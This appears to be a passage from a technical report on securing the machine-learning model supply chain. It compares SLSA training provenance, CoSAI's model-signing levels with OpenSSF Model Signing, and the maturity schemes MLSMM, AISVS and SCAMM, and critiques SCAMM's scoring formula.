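| 0 | Nothing. An engineer trains a model on any machine and uploads the weights. | Nothing |
| 1 | The training software automatically records the digest of the weights, the script and the main inputs. | Mistakes, such as starting from the wrong version of the base model |
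| 2 | A hosted platform runs the training, then generates and signs the record. | Somebody replacing the weights after training |
| 3 | Training code can't reach the signing key, and other jobs can't affect the run. The record includes anything that engineers add along the way, and the run resumes only from verified checkpoints. | An engineer forging the record, or another job tampering with a checkpoint |

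Manifests like those of *SLAI T-Rex* would meet much of what level 1 requires, and Google's signed records resemble what level 2 requires. For level 3, Chaudhuri and colleagues think the industry needs reusable training programs that support accelerators and that the person starting the run can't control. Trusted hardware could strengthen level 3, but the Build track doesn't require it.

Level 3 would still allow an incomplete list of dependencies. The record must include the dataset if an engineer chooses it as a parameter, but a valid record could omit it if the training script downloads the data itself. This omission matters more for models than for ordinary software, because it could hide all of a model's training data, whereas a similar omission in a program might hide one library.

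A Build level for training should probably require a digest for every dataset and base model, even when the producer keeps the data private. To enforce this, the platform would have to block undeclared inputs, as in the sandbox that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe. This would bring back something close to the hermetic builds of SLSA's old level 4.

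## What do the three levels of model signing measure?

SLSA's Build levels cover how an artifact was made. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose partners include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, has proposed three levels for the signed statements that accompany a model: basic artifact integrity, signature chaining and lineage, and structured attestations combined with policy. The levels appear in *Signing ML Artifacts*, which CoSAI's governing board approved on 29 September 2025.

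### Whose claims should a consumer trust?

CoSAI treats every attestation as a claim by a particular person, company or program. In an integrity claim, the example firm states that its 4-bit model has a certain digest. In a provenance claim, it states that it made the model from certain inputs by a certain process. A generic property claim can cover anything else, such as the model's score on a test. Ordinary software already has integrity and provenance claims, and CoSAI adds property claims to help people understand how a model behaves.

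Under CoSAI's "claimant model", the consumer first decides whether to trust the claimant, then checks the signature, and only then believes the claim. A consumer can trust different claimants for different claims. For example, a consumer might trust the firm about the digest but want an independent testing company's signature on the test score.

If a claim turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it, and consumers can stop trusting them. This gives a well-known laboratory a reason to be honest. This incentive is much weaker for someone with a new account and no reputation to lose, and it depends on somebody discovering that the claim was false.

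### Signing a model step by step

CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS). This isn't an independent endorsement, since one of the paper's editors, Mihai Maruseac of Google, also chairs the project that develops OMS. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents the software, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the default way of using it. If the firm signs its 4-bit model this way, the following happens:

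1. The program computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, except files that belong to Git. It can also split a large file into pieces and compute a digest of each.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. An employee logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An automated release job can use its own identity instead.
4. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a signing key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, so the firm has no long-lived key to protect.
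5. The program signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that allows additions but no deletions.
6. The program saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof of the log entry in one file, separate from the model.

To verify the model, a consumer needs the model, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. The consumer has to supply this identity because a valid signature from a stranger proves very little. The program checks the signature, the certificate and the proof of the log entry, and this check still works after the certificate has expired. It then recomputes each file's digest and compares it with the manifest. When Red Hat tried this with IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deleting the configuration file made verification fail, although the weights were unchanged.

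Producers can also use the log to detect misuse of their accounts. If an attacker signs a model with an employee's stolen account, the log will contain an unexpected entry, but the firm will notice it only if it is watching the log. If a producer signs with an ordinary key or certificate instead, there is no log entry to check.

### Why does a model need a manifest?

A signed manifest specifies which files belong together. If a producer only signed each file separately, somebody could combine the tokenizer from one version with the weights from another. Every signature would still be valid, even though the producer never released that combination.

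A producer could also treat the whole model as one block of data and sign its digest. After changing one line of the configuration, the producer would then have to recompute the digest of the whole block, including tens of gigabytes of weights. With a manifest, the program can reuse the digests of unchanged files and compute the digests of several files at once. CoSAI adds that a consumer who downloads only the safetensors version of a model can check just those files. The program can also compute a single digest of the manifest as a short identifier for the model in other records, such as SLSA provenance.

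The manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) evaluates the common practice of signing some files, such as the weights, and leaving out templates and configuration files. An attacker can change the unsigned files without invalidating the signature. Signing and checking every file prevents this attack, but the paper reports that people rarely do so on open model hubs.

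### How long does hashing take?

Signing a short manifest takes milliseconds, so most of the time is spent hashing the model. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured up to 26 seconds on a CPU for GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights and is small by current standards. That delay matters if a company verifies a model on every load, which they recommend because an insider could alter the stored files after the first check.

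The Sentry system hashes the model on the GPU, where the weights have to be loaded anyway. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The version that performed best in most tests was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on the CPU. The gain was smallest for SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Sentry currently works only on NVIDIA GPUs.

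Sentry also checks datasets, which is harder because training programs shuffle the examples and often mix data from several suppliers. It uses a digest that doesn't depend on the order of the examples:

$$D = \sum_i h(x_i) \bmod q$$

Here *h*(*x_i*) is the digest of example *i*, and *q* is a fixed number that keeps the total from growing. Sentry keeps a running total for each supplier and compares it with the total the supplier signed. However, a mismatch appears only after the program has read the entire dataset, and by then the model may have trained on the bad examples.

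In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that when a model is hashed can matter more than how fast it is hashed. Downloading 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, took 37 minutes on the test machine. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%. Hashing it after the download added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from the disk again. The test did not time the signature check itself, but for a consumer who hashes during the download, the added time is a poor reason not to verify.

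### Level 1: basic artifact integrity

At level 1, the producer signs the model as a set of files, and the signature doesn't have to cover how the producer made them. A verifier can conclude that somebody with a particular identity signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. The model could still have contained a backdoor when the producer signed it.

For example, the signature would reveal that an intruder had replaced the firm's base model on the hub. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only if consumers verify the signature and get the producer's identity or key from a source the attacker doesn't control. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from the same NGC service that provides the models. If an attacker controlled that service, a new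 user might get a false certificate along with a false model.

The timing of the signature also matters. When Google announced the first stable version of the signing library, it noted that the protection assumes a trustworthy training infrastructure. An insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. CoSAI therefore advises producers to sign a model as soon as they create it, and says a further attestation at publication is worthwhile. NVIDIA describes only a signature just before publication.

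An attacker who controls the storage could also substitute an older model that the same producer signed, perhaps one with a known flaw. The old signature would still be valid, so Kliukovkin recommends that consumers check the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version.

Existing tools support level 1 well. The OMS library signs and verifies models in any file format, although the documentation for version 1.1.1 still lists it as alpha software.

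### Level 2: signature chaining and lineage

At level 2, signed statements connect the firm's 4-bit version to the base model, a link that the laboratory's own signature can't establish. The laboratory signs the base model, and the firm signs one record for fine-tuning and another for quantisation. Each record includes the digest of the model that step started from.

A verifier can conclude that the laboratory signed the base model and that the firm claims to have built on it. The signatures alone don't prove that the firm used that model. Trusted hardware could provide better evidence for the fine-tuning. Quantisation should be easier to check, because another person can repeat it and compare the digests.

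In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether people can do this in practice. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF model repositories on Hugging Face, 198 had a model file they could assess. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. No publisher fully described the software build used, and only 19 named the release of llama.cpp, the quantisation program.

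It is possible to reproduce these files, though. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the 4-bit and 8-bit files in four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. The published information was enough for only one of the eight files. They then added two missing details: the precision used for each block of weights, and whether the compiler had merged multiplication and addition into one operation, which changes the rounding. With these, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. They also needed the publisher's calibration file, which records which weights matter most, because recalculating it gave slightly different numbers.

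For the main compressed formats, one compiler setting removed the rounding differences between the tested machines, and it raised perplexity by only 0.06% in a test on one model. Publishers could therefore make this step much easier to check with little extra work. However, all four repositories came from one publisher, so other publishers' files may have further complications.

Tools for level 2 exist separately but don't yet form a standard package. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe a section for additional information about a model, but list support for it as a future feature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, GitHub user ralphbean proposes keeping the OMS signature simple and putting provenance and bills of materials in separate attestations. Otherwise, adding a new attestation could invalidate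 the original signature.

A producer at level 2 would therefore need OMS for the files and something like SLSA provenance for the links. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the bill-of-materials formats CycloneDX and SPDX record a model's lineage but do not verify it cryptographically.

Many producers don't declare any lineage to sign. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that producers named a base model for 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and a training dataset for 7.1%. Some models had no base model to name because they were trained from scratch, but every trained model has training data.

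### Level 3: structured attestations and policy

At level 3, machine-readable attestations describe a model's development, properties and compliance status. An organisation can then use automatic rules to decide which models it will run. If a model passes, a verifier can conclude that the model has every attestation the organisation requires, that the attestations come from claimants the organisation trusts, and that their contents are acceptable.

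ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, gives an example. A producer signs a model and attaches SLSA provenance and a bill of materials. The hub adds its own signature. A company's security team downloads the model, checks these records and signs a summary of the result. A quality team runs its own tests, since it doesn't want to rely on the producer's scores, and signs the results. Before a server in production runs the model, software checks for the attestations from both teams.

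The hub's part of this example is hypothetical, because Hugging Face didn't offer such signatures when ralphbean wrote the proposal. The company in the example could do the rest without the hub's help.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an alpha-stage tool that stops a program from starting if its model's signature is invalid. The tool applies only to programs that somebody has marked for checking. It checks signatures but not test scores or training data, so it automatically enforces a level 1 guarantee. An organisation that wants everything in CoSAI's description of level 3 has to combine several tools and write its own rules.

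The attestations also need to contain the information that rules depend on. A rule about training data, for example, can't be applied usefully to a model whose bill of materials doesn't mention any. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) scored bills of materials generated from 97,940 models' repositories. The bills averaged 54.31 out of 100 for completeness. They usually identified the model but lacked detailed AI-specific documentation.

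CoSAI says that an organisation with a complete system should "gracefully degrade" its checks when a partner offers only basic signatures. But Kliukovkin, who has proposed adding signature checks to the model-serving platform KServe, argues that a missing signature must stop a model from starting. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature, and a system that then accepts the model with a warning gives no protection. The organisation could avoid this problem by deciding in advance which attestations it expects from each supplier. It could accept models without provenance from a supplier that has never published it, but treat missing provenance as a possible attack when the supplier always publishes it.

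### What does a claim to a level mean?

CoSAI describes its levels in one table, with two or three sentences for each, and gives no requirements list, test or assessment procedure. An organisation therefore can't pass or fail a level, though the levels work reasonably well as a plan for what to do next. The paper is a "Non-Standards Track" publication. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), the announcement from the standards body that hosts CoSAI, calls the levels a "staged maturity model" to help organisations adopt signing.

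It is unclear whether a level applies to a single artifact or to a whole organisation. The descriptions of levels 1 and 2 mostly concern a model and its signatures, so they could be used to grade a single artifact. Level 3 includes an organisation's policies, and the surrounding text treats all three levels as stages in an organisation's development. A firm could sign one of its ten models and call itself a level 1 organisation without contradicting anything in the table. Another firm could have strict rules about test results but no record of its models' ancestry, and it is unclear from the table whether that firm is at level 1 or level 3.

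A buyer would learn more from a specific statement. The table below suggests some, which are not part of CoSAI's paper.

| Level | What CoSAI leaves open | A more specific claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Which files need a signature, and how many of a producer's models | "We sign every file of every model we release, using this identity." |
| 2 | How far back the chain must go, and whether it includes datasets | "Our signed records give the digest of the base model, each dataset and each intermediate model." |
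| 3 | Which attestations are necessary, and whether a failed check must block a model | "Our servers refuse any model that lacks these attestations from these claimants." |

Anyone can check the level 1 claim for the models a producer has released. For level 2, a consumer can check that the records exist and that the signatures are valid, but may have to trust the producer that the records are accurate. The level 3 claim concerns the producer's own servers, so a consumer would need an audit or a demonstration to confirm it.

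### How many producers sign their models?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and marks them there with a "Signed" badge. CoSAI uses NVIDIA as its example of adoption but doesn't assign it a level. Google has tested signing on its own hub, Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signed each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, so producers didn't have to learn a new tool. Such a signature would show which account uploaded the model, but wouldn't protect against an attacker who had stolen that account. The case study calls the work an experiment and doesn't say how many models it covered.

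There doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for Hugging Face in 2026, although the completeness study counted 2,942,466 public models there. The evidence suggests that signing is still uncommon outside a few large producers and that checking signatures is less developed than signing. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that companies like NVIDIA were signing models, but checking the signatures before use was still manual.

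An older study, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), suggests that signing requirements and dedicated tools might change this. It compared Hugging Face with two registries for ordinary software packages and one for container images, and found that requirements increased the number of signatures and dedicated tools improved their quality. Model producers now have a dedicated tool, but they can usually still publish on an open hub without using it.

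## How do maturity models and graded checklists score an organisation or a system?

The Coalition for Secure AI names three levels of model signing but gives no way to score them. Three other schemes are meant to be more exact. MLSMM uses questions about an organisation's practices to give each practice a level. AISVS is a checklist for a single system, with a level attached to every item. SCAMM uses a formula to calculate a level for a whole organisation. The formula's results contradict the written descriptions of SCAMM's levels, even though it looks like the most objective method.

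### MLSMM: a level for each habit

*MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023), a research workshop paper, proposed the Machine Learning Security Maturity Model. The model takes its general form from SAMM, a maturity model for ordinary software, and its security practices from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, run by the US research organisation MITRE.

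MLSMM divides development into nine phases. Three concern data (collection, cleaning and labelling) and six concern the model (requirements, feature engineering, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring). Together, the phases contain 19 practices, each with three levels. The training phase includes model hardening, which makes a model more difficult to fool, and ensemble methods, which combine the answers of several models.

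| Practice | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model hardening | Engineers harden models as best they can, without a set method | The organisation hardens every model in a standard way | Hardening is part of training by design, not a reaction to an incident |
| Ensemble methods | The organisation uses simple ensembles, such as a majority vote | It adds or removes ensembles because of specific threats | It keeps shuffling the models so that attackers learn less about them |

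These levels measure how consistently and deliberately an organisation applies a practice, not whether the practice works. If every model in an ensemble descends from the same backdoored base model, they may all respond to the trigger, in which case a majority vote won't help. An organisation using this ensemble could still be at Level 2 or 3 for ensembles. It can reach Level 1 without thinking about security, because simple ensembles count whatever the reason for using them.

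The paper doesn't combine the 19 levels into one. Jedrzejewski and colleagues want each organisation to choose its own target for each practice, and they don't expect anyone to aim for Level 3 in every practice. This makes sense for a team deciding what to improve next, but it would be less useful to a buyer, because "we are at MLSMM Level 2" has no defined meaning unless the supplier names the practice.

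Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose using a simple questionnaire, answered on an ordered scale, to find an organisation's levels. They list creating the questionnaire and testing both it and the model with industry partners as next steps, so MLSMM is best read as an early draft.

### AISVS: a level for each requirement

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that also publishes SAMM, produces the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters on subjects such as training data, the model supply chain, access control and agents.

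Every requirement has a level from 1 to 3. OWASP recommends Level 1 for all AI systems, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that serve customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. Most production systems should aim for at least Level 2.

An AISVS level therefore starts as advice about how much protection a system needs. The example firm might choose Level 2 for a customer-service chatbot before anyone has tested it. If the firm later advertises "AISVS Level 2", a buyer should ask whether the chatbot has met that level or the firm is only aiming for it.

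*Model Lifecycle Management*, an April 2026 copy of the standard's third chapter, shows roughly how the levels differ, though the final wording may not be identical. Level 1 requirements include automated tests of input validation before a model is deployed, and automated tests of output sanitisation, which removes dangerous content from a model's answers. At Level 3, the record of a model's origin must include "an authorizing entity's identity, training data checksums, validation test results" and several other items. Level 3 also requires a dependency graph that identifies every service and agent using the model.

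The Level 3 requirements would help most after an attack. If someone found a backdoor in the firm's model, the firm could use the graph to find every application it had to switch off, and the checksums to confirm which dataset it had used for training. Level 2 does not require checksums in that record.

OWASP wants every requirement to be testable, but a requirement can be easy to test and still allow bad practice. One requirement reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can check a firm's logs against its schedule, but a schedule of replacing credentials once every ten years would also meet the requirement. The master key that LiteLLM leaked in May 2026 still worked four and a half months later. Replacing the key every month would have shut the attacker out, but a yearly schedule might not have.

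OWASP's research wiki lists the attacks each requirement defends against, the steps an auditor should take and the evidence to collect. It also covers how mature the available tools are. This guidance should help different assessors reach the same answer, and they can consult it when a requirement is vague.

OWASP's overview of the standard doesn't give a pass mark like the 80% in the 1987 method for software contractors. Presumably, a Level 2 system must meet every requirement marked 1 or 2. A single failure, such as a missing log or an unverified base model, would then lose it the level, so a buyer would learn more from the list of failures than from the level. A contract can also cite individual requirements by number, but it should include the version, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3", because OWASP may renumber them in later editions.

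Some requirements depend on people outside the firm. The firm can produce checksums for the dataset it bought, but only the laboratory that trained the base model can produce them for the original training data, which it may not have disclosed. An assessor would have to either fail the system or decide that the requirement covers only the firm's own training, so two assessors could give the same chatbot different levels.

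### SCAMM: five levels and a quantum computer

*AI Supply Chain Security* (Campbell, 2026), a journal article by an independent researcher, introduced the Supply Chain Assurance Maturity Model (SCAMM). The model's upper levels mostly address a threat that the other schemes barely cover.

A powerful enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that today's common signatures rely on, which would let its owner forge a producer's signature on any file. Campbell uses the term "harvest-now, forge-later" for attackers who collect signed models today in order to forge signatures when such a computer exists. If a hospital installed a model in 2026, reinstalled it from storage many years later and still trusted the producer's old key, it could accept a tampered copy with an apparently valid signature.

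Post-quantum signatures rely on problems that cryptographers believe a quantum computer couldn't solve efficiently. A hybrid signature combines an ordinary signature and a post-quantum one on the same content, and a verifier should accept it only if both are valid. Older software can check only the ordinary signature, but this gives it no protection against quantum forgery.

| SCAMM level | What the description requires |
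| --- | --- |
| 1. Ad hoc | Nothing. The organisation has no standard provenance records and doesn't sign its models or datasets. |
| 2. Documented | Partial provenance records, manual checks of outside models, and ordinary signatures on some artifacts |
| 3. Cryptographically verified | Complete provenance records, ordinary signatures on every model artifact, automatic integrity checks and basic attestation of the pipeline |
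| 4. PQC-safe (PQC stands for post-quantum cryptography) | Hybrid signatures on every artifact, with post-quantum protection for certificates and attestations |
| 5. Continuously attested | Post-quantum signatures alone on every artifact in use, constant checks of models and their environments, and automatic detection of unauthorised changes |

Campbell recommends at least Level 4 for national security, defence and critical infrastructure, but accepts that a model in a consumer product may not need post-quantum signatures if its owner will retire it within a year. In one illustrative scenario, a defence office that expects to use a model for about five years aims for Level 4 at the start and Level 5 by the end. In another, a company that replaces its consumer model every six months starts at Level 2 and aims for Level 3 within 18 months.

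Post-quantum signatures add very little to a model's size or to the time needed to verify it. One common type takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for an Ed25519 signature. Campbell estimates that the full provenance record and hybrid signature add about 11.8 kilobytes to a model of any size. For a 350-gigabyte model, checking the post-quantum signature would take about 54 microseconds, while hashing the weights would take a minute or more.

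Replacing hardware is a bigger problem. Organisations often keep signing keys in special devices, and most current devices can't produce post-quantum signatures. As a temporary measure at Level 4, the device can make the ordinary half of a hybrid signature while software makes the post-quantum half. The post-quantum key then lacks the device's protection, so it might be easier for an intruder to steal.

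### How SCAMM calculates a level

SCAMM scores an organisation from 0 to 1 on four dimensions: provenance, cryptography, attestation and governance. Each dimension has several weighted indicators.

| Dimension | Indicators and their default weights |
| --- | --- |
| Provenance | Model metadata 0.20; pre-training dataset lineage 0.30; dependencies on pretrained models 0.20; fine-tuning artifacts 0.20; deployment packaging 0.10 |
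| Cryptography | Artifacts with post-quantum signatures 0.40; artifacts with hybrid signatures 0.20; valid certificate chains 0.20; cryptographic agility 0.20 |
| Attestation | Builds 0.40; training pipelines 0.30; deployment and running systems 0.30 |
| Governance | Complete audit trail 0.30; frequency of risk analysis 0.20; up-to-date plans for reducing risks 0.20; Zero Trust controls 0.30 |

Cryptographic agility is the ability to change a system's signature method without redesigning the system. Zero Trust is a security approach that checks every user, device and program, even those inside the organisation's own network.

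The score for dimension *k* is

$$D_k = \sum_j w_{k,j}\, i_{k,j}$$

where *i* is the value of an indicator from 0 to 1 and *w* is its weight. The weights in each dimension add up to 1. Most indicators are shares, such as the fraction of artifacts with a signature. Suppose the example firm has complete records for model metadata, pretrained models and fine-tuning, but only half of what it needs for pre-training datasets and deployment packaging. Its provenance score is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.80.

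The next step is to compare the four scores with a table of thresholds:

| Level | Provenance | Cryptography | Attestation | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The organisation gets the highest level at which all four scores reach the threshold:

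$$L_{org} = \max\{L : D_k \ge \tau_{L,k} \text{ for every } k\}$$

Here τ is the threshold. Campbell calls this a weakest-link rule, because one low score limits the level.

In Campbell's worked example, an organisation scores 0.95 for provenance, 0.92 for cryptography, 0.88 for attestation and 0.93 for governance, an average of 0.92. It reaches Level 4 because all four scores are above 0.85. The attestation score is too low for Level 5, and Campbell presents it as the weakness to fix. But the cryptography and governance scores are also below the required 0.95, so raising attestation alone, even to 1.00, would leave the organisation at Level 4.

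### Do the scores match the descriptions?

The formula should give a firm the level whose description the firm fits, but it doesn't do so for signatures. The table below assumes that a firm treats all its artifacts the same way and has perfect scores for everything else, including certificates and agility.

| Signatures on every artifact | Level whose description fits | Cryptography score | Highest level this score allows |
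| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary only | 3 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Post-quantum only | 5 | 0.80 | 3 |

A firm with only ordinary signatures scores zero on the two signature indicators, which together carry 60% of the weight, so it can score at most 0.40, below the 0.65 required for Level 3. Yet Level 3 is described as requiring ordinary signatures and leaving organisations still vulnerable to quantum forgery.

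To reach 0.65, the firm would have to put hybrid signatures on at least about 42% of its artifacts, the smallest share *p* for which 0.40 + 0.60*p* is at least 0.65. The consumer company in Campbell's scenario, which starts with ordinary signatures, would have to do this before reaching Level 3.

Even Level 2 is hard to reach this way, because its threshold is 0.40. If 1% of the firm's certificates were invalid, its score would fall to 0.398 and it would drop to Level 1, alongside organisations that sign nothing. Level 2 is meant to describe organisations with inconsistent signing and only the beginnings of a post-quantum plan, but most of them would probably score below 0.40.

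Level 5 has the opposite problem. A firm that replaces hybrid signatures with purely post-quantum ones, as the description requires, loses the 0.20 for hybrid signatures. Its score falls from 1.00 to 0.80, too low even for Level 4. An assessor could avoid this by counting post-quantum signatures as hybrid, but *AI Supply Chain Security* defines a hybrid signature as one that also includes an ordinary signature. Under the default weights, a firm with post-quantum protection on everything must keep hybrid signatures on at least 75% of its artifacts to reach 0.95.

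The table also assumes that a hybrid signature counts towards both indicators. The paper isn't completely clear on this, since in one place it describes the measure as the percentage of artifacts with "PQC-safe or hybrid signatures". If an assessor counted hybrid signatures only towards their own indicator, a firm that used them everywhere would score 0.60 and fall to Level 2.

For provenance, Level 3 is supposed to require complete records, but the threshold is a score of 0.70. The lineage of pre-training datasets has a weight of 0.30, so a firm could know nothing about the pre-training data behind any of its models and still reach 0.70.

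The article lists different governance indicators in its text and in its table of weights, and only the Zero Trust indicator is clearly in both. The text includes automatic detection of unauthorised changes, checks on every model update, and rules that block unverified models from outside, but none of these appears by name in the table. A firm scored by the table alone might therefore get full marks for governance even if its engineers could deploy unverified models from a hub.

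The scoring method seems to have been added late. The journal abstract calls it an extension, while the abstract of the March preprint, also titled *AI Supply Chain Security*, doesn't mention it. That may explain why the numbers don't match the descriptions.

Organisations may change the weights if they document the change and keep the weakest-link rule. This would let a firm with only ordinary signatures reach Level 3, by reducing the combined weight of the two signature indicators from 0.60 to 0.35 or less. But it also lets organisations choose weights that raise their scores. A firm might score 1.00 for attesting builds and training but 0.50 for running systems. The default weights give it 0.85 for attestation, enough for Level 4. If it cut the weight for running systems from 0.30 to 0.10, it would score 0.95, enough for Level 5, without improving anything. To compare two suppliers, a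 buyer needs both sets of weights or the unweighted indicator values.

### Averages and weakest links

Campbell's weakest-link rule is meant to stop a strong score in one dimension from hiding a weak one in another. An organisation that scored 1.00 on three dimensions and 0.40 on attestation would average 0.85. That average would put it at Level 4, but the weakest-link rule puts it at Level 2.

The rule suits cases where an attacker can choose between routes. If a firm's controls stop 90% of attacks through stolen passwords but only 50% of attacks through malicious packages, a sensible attacker will use packages and succeed half the time, even though the two rates average 70%.

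But controls can also act in sequence on the same route. Suppose a malicious package must get past a scanner that catches 90% of such packages and then a sandbox that contains 50% of them. If the two work independently, only 5% get through (0.10 × 0.50), so the weaker control understates the firm's overall protection. The weakest-link rule also treats shortcomings in different SCAMM dimensions as equally serious, even though a missing signature check gives attackers a way in, while a poor audit trail mostly makes it harder to find out what happened afterwards.

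SCAMM applies the rule only between dimensions. Within a dimension it takes a weighted average, and most indicators are the share of the firm's artifacts that meet a condition. Suppose 19 of a firm's 20 artifacts have hybrid signatures. With perfect scores for certificates and agility, its cryptography score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.97, which is enough for Level 5. If the unsigned artifact is the chat template, an attacker can still change it unnoticed.

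A stricter scheme could name a few failures that no other score can make up for, such as an unsigned file that the consumer's software will load. The 1987 method partly did this with its asterisked questions, but it still allowed a contractor to miss one in ten of them.

Weakest-link rules also give an organisation no credit for improving anything except its lowest score, the problem that led SLSA to split its single scale into tracks. SCAMM's example dashboard partly avoids this by showing the four scores next to the level, and those scores would be more useful to a buyer than "Level 4" alone.

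### How have these schemes been tested?

So far there is little evidence that any of the three gives reliable results. Jedrzejewski and colleagues planned to try theirs with companies after the workshop. AISVS has a stronger practical basis because OWASP connects its requirements to known attacks and real incidents. That connection is a good argument that the requirements are relevant, but it doesn't show that two assessors would agree on whether a system meets them.

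SCAMM draws on a review of 54 policy documents, standards, academic papers and incident reports, and Campbell acknowledges that all practical validation is left to future work. One planned project will build the signing pipeline and measure its speed, and another will try to fill in the provenance records for a sample of public models. Campbell also plans a Delphi study, in which practitioners from defence, healthcare and regulated businesses would judge SCAMM's dimensions, weights and thresholds over several rounds. The study would also examine whether different assessors give the same scores.

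Some of the indicators aren't naturally expressed as fractions, so an assessor has to decide how often a firm must analyse its risks to score 1.00, or what counts as half-complete cryptographic agility. Agility alone can change the cryptography score by 0.20, which equals the gap between the thresholds for Levels 3 and 4.

Campbell allows a model that keeps learning while in use, updating at least once a minute, to be signed only at scheduled checkpoints, with an unsigned log in between. The article doesn't settle whether such a system can count as continuously attested at Level 5.

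### Self-assessment and outside verification

One of Campbell's aims is to let organisations assess themselves. Self-assessment is cheap, and a firm that only wants to find its own weaknesses has little reason to cheat. But once customers or regulators ask for a level, the firm has a reason to interpret doubtful cases in its own favour.

Even an honest firm can report too high a score if its inventory of artifacts is incomplete. A firm that has signed 18 of its 20 artifacts should report that 90% are signed, but if it has forgotten about the other two, it will report 100%. The forgotten files are probably also the ones nobody is protecting. An outside assessor could search the firm's storage for files missing from the inventory.

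Outside assessors can also test whether a control works. Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, argues that governance documents don't prove this, and that security managers need technical evidence. Beard works for LRQA, which sells security testing, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. For example, if a firm has a written rule that its servers run only signed models, a tester can try to load an unsigned one to check whether the server rejects it.

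AISVS suits this kind of testing best because an assessor can check each requirement separately. An outsider would find it harder to verify that a firm hardens its models "proactively", as MLSMM's Level 3 requires. In SCAMM, an outsider with enough access could recount the signatures and certificates but would have to use judgement to score agility.

Most customers will see only the assessor's report. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advises them to obtain a provider's audit report or certification and look for gaps that matter for their own use of the system. It also calls for checks on whether assessors are qualified and independent, and whether an assessment covers the parts of the supply chain the organisation is responsible for.

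For the example firm, that scope would cover fine-tuning, quantisation and publication. An auditor could watch the firm verify the base model's signature and confirm that its published files match its records, but would not normally have access to the laboratory that trained the base model. The audit result can also go out of date quickly. Beard notes that annual checks are under pressure because AI systems change continuously, and recommends building the AISVS requirements into everyday development.

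## How do the machine-learning levels compare with the software ones?

SLSA and S2C2F are for ordinary software, while CoSAI's signing levels, MLSMM, AISVS and SCAMM are for machine learning. The last column of this table lists only what each scheme requires for data, weights and dependencies, though a scheme's records could hold more.

| Scheme | Object graded | Levels | Evidence required | Who checks it | Data, weights and dependencies |
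| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLSA 1.2 | One built file (Build track) or one revision of source code (Source track) | Build 1–3, Source 1–4 | A provenance record, with a signature from Build level 2 upwards; a signed summary for a source revision | Anyone with the file and its record, though trust in the build platform may depend on an audit | Data and weights only as inputs or outputs of a build; the list of dependencies may be incomplete |
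| S2C2F | An organisation's use of open-source code | 4 | Procedures, tools and records, such as an inventory of libraries | The organisation, using an assessment guide | Dependencies in detail; no specific requirements for data or weights |
| CoSAI | A model and its signatures; at level 3, also an organisation's rules | 3 | Signatures, then signed lineage, then attestations | Anyone can check signatures; checking the rules takes inside access | Weights and parent models; unclear for datasets at level 2 |
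| MLSMM | Each of 19 practices in an organisation | 3 per practice | Answers to a questionnaire, still to be written | The organisation | Data and models; no separate phase for dependencies |
| AISVS 1.0 | One AI system | 3, attached to requirements | Test results, logs and settings for each requirement | The developer or an outside auditor | Separate chapters on training data, model management and the model supply chain |
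| SCAMM | A whole organisation | 5 | Scores on four dimensions, mostly shares of artifacts that meet a condition | The organisation; an outsider can recount some of the shares | All three, as weighted parts of the provenance score |

### Files, systems and organisations

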